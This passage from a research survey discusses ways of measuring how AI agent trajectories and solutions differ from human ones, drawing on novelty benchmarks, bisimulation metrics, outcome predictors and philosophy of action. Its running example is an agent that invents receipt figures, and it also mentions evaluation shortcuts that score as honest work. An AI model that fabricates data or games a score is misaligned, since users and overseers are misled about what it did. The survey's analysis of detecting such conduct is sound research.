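InnoGym reports the average distance between human solutions to each task, which gives a partial human-human baseline for these scores. This average is 69.1 for circle packing and 63.2 for cell images. In 13 of the 18 cases where a scaffold made a valid submission, its novelty was below the average human distance for that task, so the agent's method was closer to some human solution than two human solutions are to each other on average. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because novelty is the distance to the nearest human solution, which is usually smaller than an average distance. A better baseline would be the distance from each human solution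 to its nearest human neighbour.

### Testing the distance against human judgement

Zhang and colleagues tested their distance measure in two experiments. The first used EquiBench, a collection of programs grouped by whether they do the same thing. Each of 50 triplets had a base program, a copy with superficial changes such as renamed variables, and an equivalent program with a different algorithm or implementation. The average distance from the base was 1.00 for the superficial copies and 9.75 for the others.

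The encoding therefore ignores wording, which is this view's first requirement. But 9.75, a little over 2 of the 24 points available, is low for programs chosen because their algorithms or implementations differ. Perhaps this is because short programs have no data cleaning or experiments that could differ, so most dimensions add nothing to the average.

Three computer science students scored eight of these triplets. They gave the different algorithms an average of 16.7, close to the judge model's 15.6, and the superficial copies an average of 0, compared with the model's 1.0. However, in two of the eight triplets, the model missed a difference in method that the students saw, and in one of those two it rated the superficial copy as the more novel program.

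The second experiment used published methods from three areas of AI research. In each area, the researchers chose a reference method, a second method that takes the same general approach, and a third that takes a different one. One PhD student from each area scored the distances from the reference, and so did the model. In all three areas, both the student and the model scored the third method as further away than the second. In the area concerned with building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, the model gave the third method 54.2 and the second 50.0, a difference of one point on one dimension. The student gave them 66.7 and 41.7.

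The study reports correlations of at least 0.99 between the model and the PhD students. Each is based on only three pairs, and even random scores would put three pairs in the right order one time in six.

In both experiments, people used the same six-dimension rubric as the model. The agreement between them suggests that the model can apply the rubric, but it can't show that the rubric measures originality, because both sets of scores were averaged in the same way. The experiments also used short programs and published research, so they didn't test the distance on failed or half-working submissions like the cell classifiers. A good result with one prompt also may not hold with another, since *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt can substantially change the accuracy of novelty judgements.

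### Groups of attempts with the same plan

Hu and colleagues give a judge model several attempts at one problem and ask it to group those that follow the same plan, instead of scoring distances. They use the groups in reinforcement learning, where models often settle on one way of solving a problem and stop trying others.

During training, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. A larger model from the same family reads all eight, including the reasoning, and groups them. The prompt requires "strictly high-level" criteria, so differences in sub-steps do not create a new group. For example, solving a physics problem by conservation of energy and by Newton's second law are different plans, but solutions that differ only in their choice of coordinates belong in the same group.

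An ordinary version of the training compares each attempt's reward $r$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for that problem. Hu and colleagues multiply the result by a weight that depends on $f$, the number of attempts in the same group:

$$A=\frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}.$$

A larger $A$ makes the model more likely to repeat the attempt. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. When $\alpha=0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary version.

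Suppose six of eight attempts use the quadratic formula, and five of those six are correct. Of the other two, one factors the equation correctly and one guesses wrongly. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every correct attempt would ordinarily get 0.58 and every wrong one −1.73. With $\alpha=1$, the factoring attempt still gets 0.58 but each correct use of the formula gets only 0.10, so the rare correct plan has about six times the influence of the common one.

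The weight also applies to mistakes. The attempt that misuses the formula gets −0.29, but the wrong guess gets the full −1.73 because it is alone in its group. A model is therefore penalised more for failing with an unusual plan than with a common one, so the method encourages rare plans only when they already work some of the time.

The table shows the results for the model Qwen2.5-7B. Each figure is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, averaged over values of $k$ from 1 to 64.

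| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | Extra weight for rare plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| MedCaseReasoning, medicine | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

Ordinary training made the model worse on AIME by this measure, as one would expect if it had stopped trying alternatives. Adding the extra weight reversed this decline. The gains in physics and medicine were small, and when the average covered up to 256 attempts, the trained model only matched the original on Humanity's Last Exam (0.291 for both).

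On that exam, Hu and colleagues also compared their method with one that preserves variety among individual tokens instead of whole plans. With Qwen3-8B, the plan-based method scored 0.217 and the token-based method scored 0.205. This is modest evidence that plans are the more useful unit. The two methods also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would be to run the same training with groups based on wording.

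A plan counts as rare if it is rare among the model's own eight attempts, so even a plan found in every textbook can get extra weight. Hu and colleagues also collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, merged those that shared a plan, and checked how many of the human plans appeared among 32 attempts by the model. Training increased coverage on four problems and left it the same on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five human plans to all five. The model therefore recovered more of what people already do. The check cannot detect a plan that no person has used, because every correct attempt has to match one of the human plans.

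The groups also depend on how the prompt distinguishes a plan from a step. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, count two solutions as different if their intermediate steps vary significantly or if one is much simpler. Two proofs that use the same plan but carry it out differently could be one solution idea for Hu and colleagues and two for Ye and colleagues, so the two descriptions may be at different levels of abstraction even if both are called "the method".

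### How many solutions someone collected

The reference sets for solution ideas differ in size. NeoCoder has 30 human solutions per problem, InnoGym has between one and seven, and Universe of Thoughts has three or four. A method that one solver in ten would use will usually be missing from three randomly chosen solutions, but it will be missing from 30 only 4 percent of the time.

Ye and colleagues tried to measure this effect. They showed models some of the known human solutions to a competition problem and asked for a different one. Three judge models compared each correct answer with the solutions shown and, if it differed from them, with the remaining human solutions. On average, 95 percent of the answers that differed from the solutions shown also differed from all the remaining human solutions. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can go beyond existing human knowledge.

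A less exciting explanation may be that the model's answers usually had no known solutions left to match. The test had 400 problems and 605 known solutions, and 246 of the problems had only one. Each problem contributed one case for each known solution, showing the model one solution, then two, and so on up to all of them. In 400 of the 605 cases, the model had therefore seen every known solution, so an answer that was new in the first comparison was automatically new in the second. If the new answers were spread evenly over the cases, the 5 percent that did match came from the other 205, where the rate would be about 15 percent. Even in those cases, there were usually only one or two further solutions to match.

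Novelty scores also depend on which solutions people collect. For InnoGym, three people independently searched for solutions to each task, which should have reduced oversights. They looked for high-ranking competition entries and kept only programs that ran and came close to their reported scores, while agents' submissions had to pass only the much weaker validity check. The reference set therefore lacks the simple, poor methods that many beginners must have tried, and an agent that submits one can look original because nobody published it. This may partly explain why the nearly useless cell classifier had the highest novelty. Collecting more winning entries would not fix this problem.

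Comparing solution ideas can work with a fairly small sample of human solutions. Lu and colleagues consider 30 solutions sufficient because the techniques in them overlap so much. Coarse descriptions in general have this advantage, since people may write a great many different programs for an easy problem but use only a handful of methods, and a modest sample can cover most of those methods. Comparing each human solution with the rest shows whether the sample does cover them.

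Zhang and colleagues accept that limited coverage may bias their scores. They treat novelty as relative to what is known at the time, and would add each accepted innovation to the reference set, after which similar solutions would no longer count as new. This makes a claim of novelty more modest but easier to check, because it requires showing only that a method differs from three named competition entries, not that no person has thought of it.

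### What the finished solution leaves out

Comparing only finished solutions also removes the evidence of how an agent reached them. If the finished solution in the receipts task is the script, a careful summary would separate route (e), because its script contains invented figures. But it would merge routes (c) and (d), because comparing the rows with the images does not change the script. If the finished solution is only the spreadsheet, even the invented figures may go unnoticed.

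Suppose an agent submits a method it copied from an obscure web page. If the reference set contains the method, the low novelty score is correct. If it doesn't, the agent appears to have invented it. The trajectory would show the visit to the page, but the finished program would not. A small reference set is therefore more misleading when the analyst has discarded the trajectory.

One argument for comparing solution ideas is that how a method was found does not affect whether it is new. If one agent finds an algorithm by trying ten thousand variants and another derives it from a theorem, they have produced the same algorithm. This argument is convincing for claims about the solution, but it doesn't support claims about how the agent works or whether it deserves the credit.

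Some methods also include part of the process in the comparison. The judge model used by Hu and colleagues reads the full reasoning as well as the answer, since the same number can come from factoring or from a guess. This works well in mathematics because the reasoning is most of the solution. An office-work agent's trajectory also contains failed commands, abandoned files and searches, and a summary of the plan would omit most of them.

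Leaving out the process can hide originality as well as misconduct. One version of Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's system looks for an analogy in an unrelated field, extracts its mechanism and uses it to write a scientific hypothesis. On 100 tasks, it found an analogy for essentially every one, but the final text often left out much of the mechanism. On a scale from 0 to 1, the amount preserved averaged 0.53 when the hypothesis beat the one from a standard search method and 0.43 when it didn't.

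In one failed case, the system had to explain why people keep buying the same snacks from vending machines. When a person rewrote the final hypothesis using an analogy the system had already found, the hypothesis's average rank among six methods improved from fourth to between first and second. Comparing the original hypotheses would have missed this analogy because it appeared only in the trajectory.

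## The case for grouping trajectories by their consequences

Every description so far depends on someone's judgment about what is worth keeping. The tasks themselves don't determine TraceProbe's action types, NeoCoder's techniques or InnoGym's dimensions. Some researchers would rather derive the description from the purpose of the comparison. They would treat two trajectories as the same when no difference between them matters for the outcome the comparison has to predict. If that outcome is the accuracy of a spreadsheet, the description can ignore the choice between Excel and an online sheet, but it has to include a skipped check because that changes the chance of an error.

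### Bisimulation

Bisimulation is the exact form of this idea. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces it to work on concurrent programs by Milner in 1980 and Park in 1981. Researchers later applied it to Markov decision processes, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities for which state comes next.

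Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, write the condition as

$$s\sim s' \iff \text{for every action } a:\; r_s^a=r_{s'}^a \;\text{ and }\; P_s^a(C)=P_{s'}^a(C)\ \text{for every group } C,$$

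where $r_s^a$ is the reward and $P_s^a(C)$ is the probability of moving into group $C$. The definition looks circular, since the groups appear in their own definition, but a simple procedure finds them. It starts with all states in one group and splits off those with different rewards. It then splits any group whose members differ in their chances of reaching some other group, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is the coarsest grouping that satisfies the condition.

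Grouping bisimilar states loses nothing needed for predicting reward. If the same sequence of actions is taken from two bisimilar states, the first action earns the same reward from either state and leads to each group with the same probability. Every state within a group also earns the same reward for the second action, and the same reasoning applies to each later action. All future rewards therefore have the same probabilities, so someone who knows only the group can predict them as well as someone who knows the exact state. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm for building the reduced model, which can then be used to solve the original task.

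Bisimulation groups states, but it can be extended to trajectories by treating everything that has happened in a run so far as its current state. Two unfinished trajectories then belong together if the same rewards would follow with the same probabilities, whatever the solver did next. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) makes a formal connection of this kind by characterising bisimulation through the equivalence of trajectories.

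The condition is demanding because it must hold "whatever the solver did next". Suppose two agents have identical drafts open, but only one has saved a backup. They get the same result if both submit the draft, but if both try a risky edit, only the agent with the backup can recover. So the two histories are not equivalent, even if neither agent ever makes the edit.

Comparing people with agents is also difficult because bisimulation compares the same action in both states, and a person's click is not the same action as an agent's command. Rosas describes a similar problem in walking, where moving the free leg forward requires a right-leg command when the left foot is planted and a left-leg command when the right foot is. A homomorphism, a looser relative of bisimulation, matches actions by what they do in each state instead of by name. Comparing a typist with a script would need something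 like it. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing states that belong to different decision processes.

### Allowing small differences

Exact bisimulation is too strict for real data. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that a tiny change in a probability can separate two equivalent states. Probabilities estimated from recordings always contain errors of that size, so exact bisimulation would merge almost no states.

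Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. In a common version, the distance between two states is

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big\{|r_s^a-r_{s'}^a|+\gamma\,W(P_s^a,P_{s'}^a;d)\Big\}.$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The term $W$ measures how far probability must move to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. Each move contributes the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two states, and $W$ is the smallest possible total. Total variation counts any two different states as completely different, but $W$ is small if the probability only has to move between states that lead to similar rewards.

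Suppose three drafts of a program would pass their tests with probabilities of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.50, a pass earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Exact bisimulation puts each draft in its own group. The distance between the first two is $0.9\times0.01=0.009$, while the first and third are 0.36 apart. Here the distances equal the differences in expected discounted reward, and in general they are upper bounds on those differences.

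Someone still has to choose how much distance to tolerate, and the result can be awkward. If three drafts have pass probabilities of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 and the tolerance is 0.05, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. However, the tolerance specifies how much error in predicted reward is acceptable, which "medium detail" does not.

Rosas treats the choice as a trade between detail and loss, using rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. The method looks for a description that minimises

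$$I(\bar S;S)+\lambda\,I(\bar A;S,A\mid\bar S)+\beta\,\bar\Delta.$$

The first two terms measure how much information the shorter description keeps about states and about actions. The last term, $\bar\Delta$, is the average loss from replacing each state and action with its representative, measured by a distance like the one above. A larger $\beta$ gives a finer description, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on detail about actions relative to detail about states.

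Rosas's algorithm starts with a coarse abstraction and adds detail during learning. Early on, most of the error comes from not having solved even the simplified problem, so extra detail would be wasted. Once that error has fallen to the size of the error caused by the simplification, the algorithm increases $\beta$ to add detail.

The table shows how much of the full description three methods kept on small simulated tasks. A value of 1 means no compression. The adaptive figures are for the first description with which the algorithm performed optimally.

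| Task | State-action pairs | Exact state bisimulation | Homomorphism | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi (collecting and delivering passengers) | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| DoorKey (finding a key, then a door) | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

Exact state bisimulation compressed nothing on any of the three tasks. The adaptive method discarded most of the detail, and what it discarded depended on the task. In Four Rooms it mainly merged states, while in Taxi it mainly merged actions, because picking up and dropping off passengers matter only in a few situations.

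In another test, an agent had to keep a ring of up to seven computers running. The learned descriptions kept most information about local patterns of failure, such as which machines in a row of three were down. Nobody had specified these patterns in advance, so grouping by consequences can sometimes produce features that a person would recognise.

The adaptive method could discard more than bisimulation because it tolerated errors that didn't affect the best course of action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* likewise requires an abstraction to preserve near-optimal behaviour, as well as to be efficient to learn and to save time in planning or learning. But when agents are compared with people, many of the runs go badly, and a description good enough for choosing the best action may merge two quite different mistakes. The adaptive method also minimises an average loss, so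 a serious difference in a very rare situation may have little influence on the description.

### Learning what matters from successful runs

Three approximate forms of this view need no table of rewards and probabilities, because they learn from recorded runs which differences matter.

The oldest paper is *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2016). Novelty search rewards simulated robots for behaving unlike earlier ones, so it needs a description of behaviour to measure novelty. Researchers usually wrote that description by hand, for example by using the robot's final position in a maze.

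Their robots had ten on-off sensors for walls and the direction of the goal, and could turn left, turn right or move forward. The basic description lists, for each combination of sensor readings, how often the robot chose each action. This gives $2^{10}\times3=3{,}072$ numbers, many of them irrelevant to reaching the goal. Meyerson and colleagues therefore learned a weight for each number from training mazes. Their more successful rule sets the weight of feature $k$ to

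$$w_k=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}|s_k-\bar\imath_k|^{\alpha},$$

where $S$ is the set of successful behaviours and $\bar\imath_k$ is the feature's average among the first robots tried in runs that later succeeded. A feature gets a high weight if successful robots differ greatly from those first attempts. The exponent $\alpha$, which was 8 in the performance tests, concentrates the weight on the strongest features.

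Eight of the ten features with the largest weights involved moves that went against heading straight for the goal, a strategy that often leads to a dead end in a maze. Nine of the ten features with the smallest nonzero weights involved moves that can't occur on a shortest route. Meyerson and colleagues then tested the weights on new mazes, usually 5,000 of each of six kinds. Searches using the learned description solved more mazes of every kind than searches using the final position, the sequence of actions or the unweighted description. They also beat a search that rewarded progress towards the goal.

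In two kinds of maze, the robot could wander outside into a forest, and it had extra sensors for trees. The learned descriptions worked better when the training mazes were closed, so that no robot ever met a tree. The basic description gives all three actions equal probability in any situation a robot never encountered, so tree features had the same value in every training run and the formula gave them a weight of exactly 0. Ignoring trees helped here because they were only a distraction, but the learned descriptions would also have ignored them if touching a tree had damaged the robot.

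### Predicting success from a run's steps

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Its system, Precog-RM, turns each action and each response from the environment into an embedding, and a small neural network combines these into a single 128-number embedding of the whole trajectory. During training, the network learns to place successful runs of a task close together and far from failed runs. For a new task, Precog-RM averages the trajectory embeddings of some labelled successes and, separately, those of some labelled failures. It then predicts the outcome of another run by checking which average is closer to that run's embedding.

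Gill and colleagues collected 50 runs per task from each of three models, on tasks where each model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They held back a third of the tasks for testing. The table gives the chance that Precog-RM ranks a random success above a random failure on the same task, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
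| Customer service (Tau2-Bench) | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| Function calls (BFCLv3) | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.873 |
| Medical diagnosis (AgentClinic) | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.781 |

These figures use about 33 labelled runs of each test task. With only two successful and two failed runs, Precog-RM matched the best simpler method given eight of each. It also worked on models absent from its training, though slightly less well. On a set of tasks absent from training, such as diagnosis after training on customer service, it did no better than the same network with random weights, so what matters apparently has to be learned separately for each kind of work.

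The network leaves out the agent's written reasoning. Gill and colleagues tested the effect of this omission on customer-service runs by Qwen3-Next-80B, the only one of the three models whose reasoning is visible. With a simpler classifier, actions and responses alone scored 0.910, reasoning alone scored 0.886, and all of them together scored 0.906. Reasoning predicts success, but adding it to the recorded steps did not improve the prediction. This evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks, and it concerns only success. Reasoning could still help explain how an agent earned its score.

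The network also ignores the order of steps, so a run in which the agent cancels a booking and then asks the customer for permission would get the same embedding as one in which it asks first, if the texts of the steps were identical. Adding position information lowered the network's score from 0.906 to 0.814 in a preliminary test on the same model and tasks. Order did matter for GPT-5-mini's function calls, where a simple classifier that read steps in sequence scored 0.948, compared with 0.873 for Precog-RM.

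### Attempts that affect training alike

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group a model's attempts at a problem by a different kind of consequence, namely how training on one attempt changes the probability of the others.

For each attempt $\tau_i$ at a problem $Q$, they take the gradient $U_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid Q)$, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that attempt more likely. The coupling kernel compares two such directions:

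$$K_{ij}=U_i^{\top}U_j.$$

If $K_{ij}$ is positive, rewarding attempt $j$ also makes attempt $i$ more likely. If it is negative, rewarding one suppresses the other. Two attempts are neighbours if their coupling is positive and they respond almost alike to every attempt under examination:

$$\max_k|K_{ik}-K_{jk}|\le\epsilon\,\max_{a,b}|K_{ab}|.$$

Attempts belong to the same strategy when they have exactly the same neighbours. This avoids the problem that a tolerance caused with the drafts above.

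Suppose three attempts have the kernel

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}100&97&4\\97&99&6\\4&6&90\end{pmatrix}.$$

Huang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05, so the threshold here is 5. The first two rows differ by at most 3, so those attempts count as one strategy. The third row is far from both, so the third attempt counts as a separate strategy.

Huang and colleagues compared these groups with ordinary solution methods, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled the method in each answer. Pairs of answers with the same method had much stronger positive coupling than pairs with different methods, whose coupling was weak or negative. They report that the strategies correspond to distinct solution methods. This is encouraging because the kernel contains no information about what a method is. But answers that share a method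 usually share wording too, and similar wording could produce similar gradients. A stricter test would compare answers that use the same method in very different words.

The kernel can also separate attempts for reasons unrelated to method. If one attempt's gradient points the same way as another's but is half as large, their rows differ by half of the larger diagonal entry, which can far exceed the threshold. Conversely, one attempt with a very large gradient raises the threshold for all the others and may merge them. The groups also depend on the model and its stage of training. The kernel needs only text, so a researcher could compute it for solutions written by people, but the result would describe how the model responds to those solutions rather than how people think.

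Huang and colleagues can draw quite fine distinctions between strategies. In one of their case studies, two strategies for finding the eighth term of a geometric sequence both find the common ratio and apply the same formula. One then cancels powers of 3 and 5, while the other multiplies everything out and simplifies the fraction at the end. Hu and colleagues told their judge model to ignore differences in sub-steps, so they would presumably have put both in one group.

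Keeping several strategies in use improved training. Qwen3-4B scored 43.3 percent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, after ordinary training. It scored 56.7 percent when Huang and colleagues prompted it with four methods per problem during training and prevented any one method from dominating. With the prompts alone, it scored 43.3 percent. However, they defined the groups for this training by the methods named in the prompts, because tracking gradients was impractical. The gain therefore supports grouping by method more directly than it supports the kernel.

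### When only the score counts

The hardest case for this view is an honest run and a dishonest one with the same score. If the comparison only has to predict the score, the two belong in the same group by definition. An agent that invents the figures for five receipts is grouped with someone who typed them in carefully if the scoring checks only that the spreadsheet has plausible entries. Evaluation shortcuts are an even worse problem, because grouping by score puts every successful shortcut with honest work.

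In the medical tasks in *Divergent Paths*, an AI doctor questions a simulated patient, may order tests, and succeeds if its diagnosis is right. Gill and colleagues reran the scenarios without letting the doctor order tests, and counted a drop in success only if it was clearly greater than 10 percentage points. They found no such drop in 83 percent of scenarios for GPT-5-mini, 72 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B and 62 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some real drops may have been missed, but a doctor who orders the right scan and one who relies on general knowledge would often score the same. Gill and colleagues left the scenarios without a confirmed drop out of their evaluation because the recorded steps had little effect on the outcome. Anyone comparing AI doctors with human ones would probably want to keep them, since whether a doctor ordered the tests matters to patients even when the diagnosis is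 right.

The three approximate forms do not all merge runs with equal scores. Huang and colleagues compared only correct answers, all with the same reward, and still found separate groups. But runs with similar effects on training can have different effects on a customer. Two scripts that share nearly all their text may well have similar gradients even if one contains made-up numbers.

Defenders of the view can reply that the score was the wrong thing to predict, and that the predictions can also cover harms and side effects. The formal theory allows this, since *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* notes that any further observable quantities must match along with the transition probabilities. These quantities might include whether each figure came from a receipt, whether private data left the computer, or whether the customer agreed before the agent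 cancelled a booking.

The exact definition is stronger still because it covers actions that nobody took. If checking the spreadsheet against the receipts is a possible action and its result is on the list, invented figures and real ones fall into different groups even when nobody checks. A description learned from past runs can separate them this way only if some of those runs included a check.

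The drawback is that someone must write the list beforehand. Rosas's method also starts with a measure of loss, and no later calculation can recover a difference that this measure sets to zero. Learned descriptions also need examples. Precog-RM can't compute an average for a kind of harm that appears in no labelled run, so it would assign a run with a new kind of harm to whichever existing average was closer.

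A list of consequences is hardest to write for unforeseen conduct, which is what claims of novelty are about. If no person has solved a task in a certain way, people have had little reason to list what could go wrong with it. Listing everything that might matter, such as every changed file and every message sent, brings the comparison back towards the raw log's level of detail.

Grouping trajectories by their consequences still involves choosing a level of abstraction, because someone has to decide what to put on the list of consequences. But this decision is easier to make. A manager can say whether it matters that the customer agreed first, but would struggle to say how detailed a description should be. Mistakes are also easier to repair. If something left off the list turns out to matter, an analyst who has kept the raw recordings can add it and regroup the old runs, provided the recordings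 contain the necessary information.

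## The case that no single level is right

A list of the consequences that matter can determine how to describe a trajectory only for people who agree on the list. A manager may care whether the customer agreed to a cancellation, while an engineer wants to know why one agent takes five times as many steps as another, and neither is mistaken. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that any behavior has many true descriptions, and that which one to use depends on the question. If they are right, there is no single correct level to look for, and a comparison should report several.

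### The man at the pump

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagined a man pumping water into the cistern of a house from a source that someone has contaminated. He moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the household. Anscombe's answer, which Pfeifer (1989) quotes in *Actions and Other Events*, is that he is doing one thing, not four. In these circumstances, moving his arm is operating the pump, operating the pump is replenishing the supply, and replenishing the supply is poisoning the household.

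As he pumps, the man also contracts certain muscles and beats out a rhythm with the handle, perhaps without intending either. Anscombe's test for an intentional action is whether the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason, applies to it. The man can reject the question by answering that he didn't know he was doing that. If he doesn't know the water is poisoned, he poisons the household, but not intentionally.

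Asking "Why?" repeatedly also puts the descriptions in order. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention*, the man moves his arm because he is pumping water, and he pumps because he is replenishing the supply. Workflow steps come from asking much the same questions. An agent runs a script to get the figures from the receipts, and it gets the figures so that it can fill the spreadsheet.

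This order runs from means to ends, which is not the same as from fine to coarse. One person could fill the cistern with buckets, and another could work a pump whose pipe had burst. "Operating the pump" therefore groups pumping that fills the cistern with pumping that doesn't, while "replenishing the supply" groups pumping with carrying buckets. Moving from an action to its purpose adds some information and loses some.

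The same true description can also fit two solvers with different intentions. In the receipts task, a clerk who misreads a 7 as a 1 unknowingly enters a false figure in the spreadsheet. The agent on route (e) also enters false figures, but it invents them. Whether an AI agent intends anything is a separate question, but its script can show whether a number came from a misreading or was written into it from the start. Comparing only the errors in the finished files would miss this difference.

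In another of Anscombe's examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list doesn't match his basket, he has made a mistake in his shopping, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list is a mistake in the record. An agent's written plan resembles the shopper's list, and its log resembles the detective's. When the plan mentions a check and the log contains none, an analyst should report both the plan and the log as they are, since changing either to fit the other would hide the lapse.

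### One act or many

Donald Davidson also held that one action can have many descriptions. In an example from a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. His reason for acting explains the action only under some of these descriptions. Wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

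Davidson compares such descriptions to an accordion. We can say that a queen moved her hand, that she emptied a vial into the king's ear, or that she killed the king. The description stretches to include more consequences, but the event stays the same. Once she has moved her hand, the poison kills the king without any further action from her.

Alvin Goldman disagreed in a 1970 book and restated his case in *Action and Crime* (1994). He holds that every act is an instance of exactly one property, so flipping the switch and turning on the light are two acts. In one of his arguments, Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room. If playing the piano and putting Dolly to sleep were the same act, they would have the same effects, so putting Dolly to sleep would have woken Molly, which seems false.

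Davidson's side replies that a causal claim may sound odd without being false. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) illustrates this with a shooting. It sounds strange to say that killing Smith caused the gun to go off, but the killing consisted in pulling the trigger, so the sentence may still be true. Goldman answers that nobody has explained why the claim in the piano case sounds odd, and that the simplest explanation is that it is false.

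Comparing an agent with a person doesn't require settling the dispute between Davidson and Goldman. As Goldman points out, both sides accept that killing and curling a finger are different types of act, and disagree only about whether a particular killing is a particular curling of a finger. A clerk and an agent never perform the same particular act, so "they did the same thing" has to mean that their acts were of the same type. For Davidson, each performs one act, and some descriptions fit both acts while others fit only one. For Goldman, each performs many acts, some of which have a counterpart among the other's. On either theory, a full comparison lists what the two share and what they don't.

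Another of Goldman's arguments is useful to an analyst whichever side of the debate is right. John, tense after a quarrel with his wife, answers the telephone with a very loud "hello". The tension explains why he was loud, but he would have said "hello" anyway. Similarly, suppose an agent writes a script because its scaffold offers only a command line, and puts invented figures in it because it couldn't read the photographs. The choice of tool and the fabrication have different causes, even though both occur in the same file. A single similarity score would combine the agent's differences from people in tools and in the source of the figures, although only the difference in tools is evidence about the scaffold.

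Goldman's view also makes actions awkward to count. If John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, Goldman has to avoid concluding that she got several kisses. He says that there was one instance of kissing, one of kissing tenderly and one of kissing on the cheek, but that only one of them is an instance of precisely "kissing". Courts face a similar difficulty. Pfeifer quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley on a woman who shot her boyfriend and received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and seven more for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asks how the two possessions can each deserve their own punishment if they were one action.

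Anyone who compares trajectories at several levels can count the same difference more than once. If an agent writes a script for something people type by hand, it will differ from them in key presses, in tools and probably in the number of windows it opens. These are three descriptions of one difference, so together they give little more evidence than any one would.

### Alike in what respect

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argues against the idea that things are simply more or less alike. Any two things share some property, so sharing one can't be enough to make them similar, and no two things share every property, so similarity can't require that.

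Counting shared properties seems a natural compromise, but Goodman shows that it ranks nothing. He treats a property as the class of things that have it. With $n$ things in the world, a class that contains two particular things may include or leave out each of the other $n-2$, so every pair shares exactly

$$2^{\,n-2}$$

properties. For the five routes in the receipts task, this gives $2^3=8$ shared properties for every pair. The invented figures have as much in common with careful typing as with the honest script. To get any other answer, someone must decide which properties matter.

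Which properties matter in a comparison depends on who is making it. In Goodman's airport example, a spectator may group luggage by colour and shape, while the pilot is more concerned with weight and the passengers with destination and owner. Goodman also imagines three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, and one of water coloured red by a drop of vegetable dye. The plain water and the acid look alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

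Goodman applies the same reasoning to conduct. Someone who repeatedly hits a tennis ball against a barn door may move quite differently each time. A person who has just swatted a fly and is told to do that again may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the movements. Two performances are of the same symphony if they follow the same score, however different they sound. The theory under test determines which features have to match when an experiment is repeated, and he thinks our purposes and interests determine this for ordinary actions.

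Goodman goes further, claiming that the word "similar" becomes superfluous once someone names the respect. Saying that the agent and the clerk are similar in having read the receipts means only that both read the receipts. This is good advice for reporting results, because readers learn more from a plain statement of what the solvers shared than from a similarity of 73 out of 100. But some similarity scores are still useful. Goodman allows that if many laboratory methods for ordering colours or tones agree, the result can serve as a standard measure of similarity under those conditions, though he adds that the laboratory creates this measure rather than discovering it. A score for trajectories has the same limited standing when its procedure is fixed and known.

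Another of his examples applies to studies that average the similarity of pairs. One disc is red and blue, a second is blue and yellow, and a third is yellow and red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Likewise, an agent could use the same tool as one person and have the same habit of checking as another, while those two people share only their order of work. High similarity between pairs therefore doesn't show that there is a single human way of doing the task that the agent could follow or depart from.

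### Searching for new behaviour

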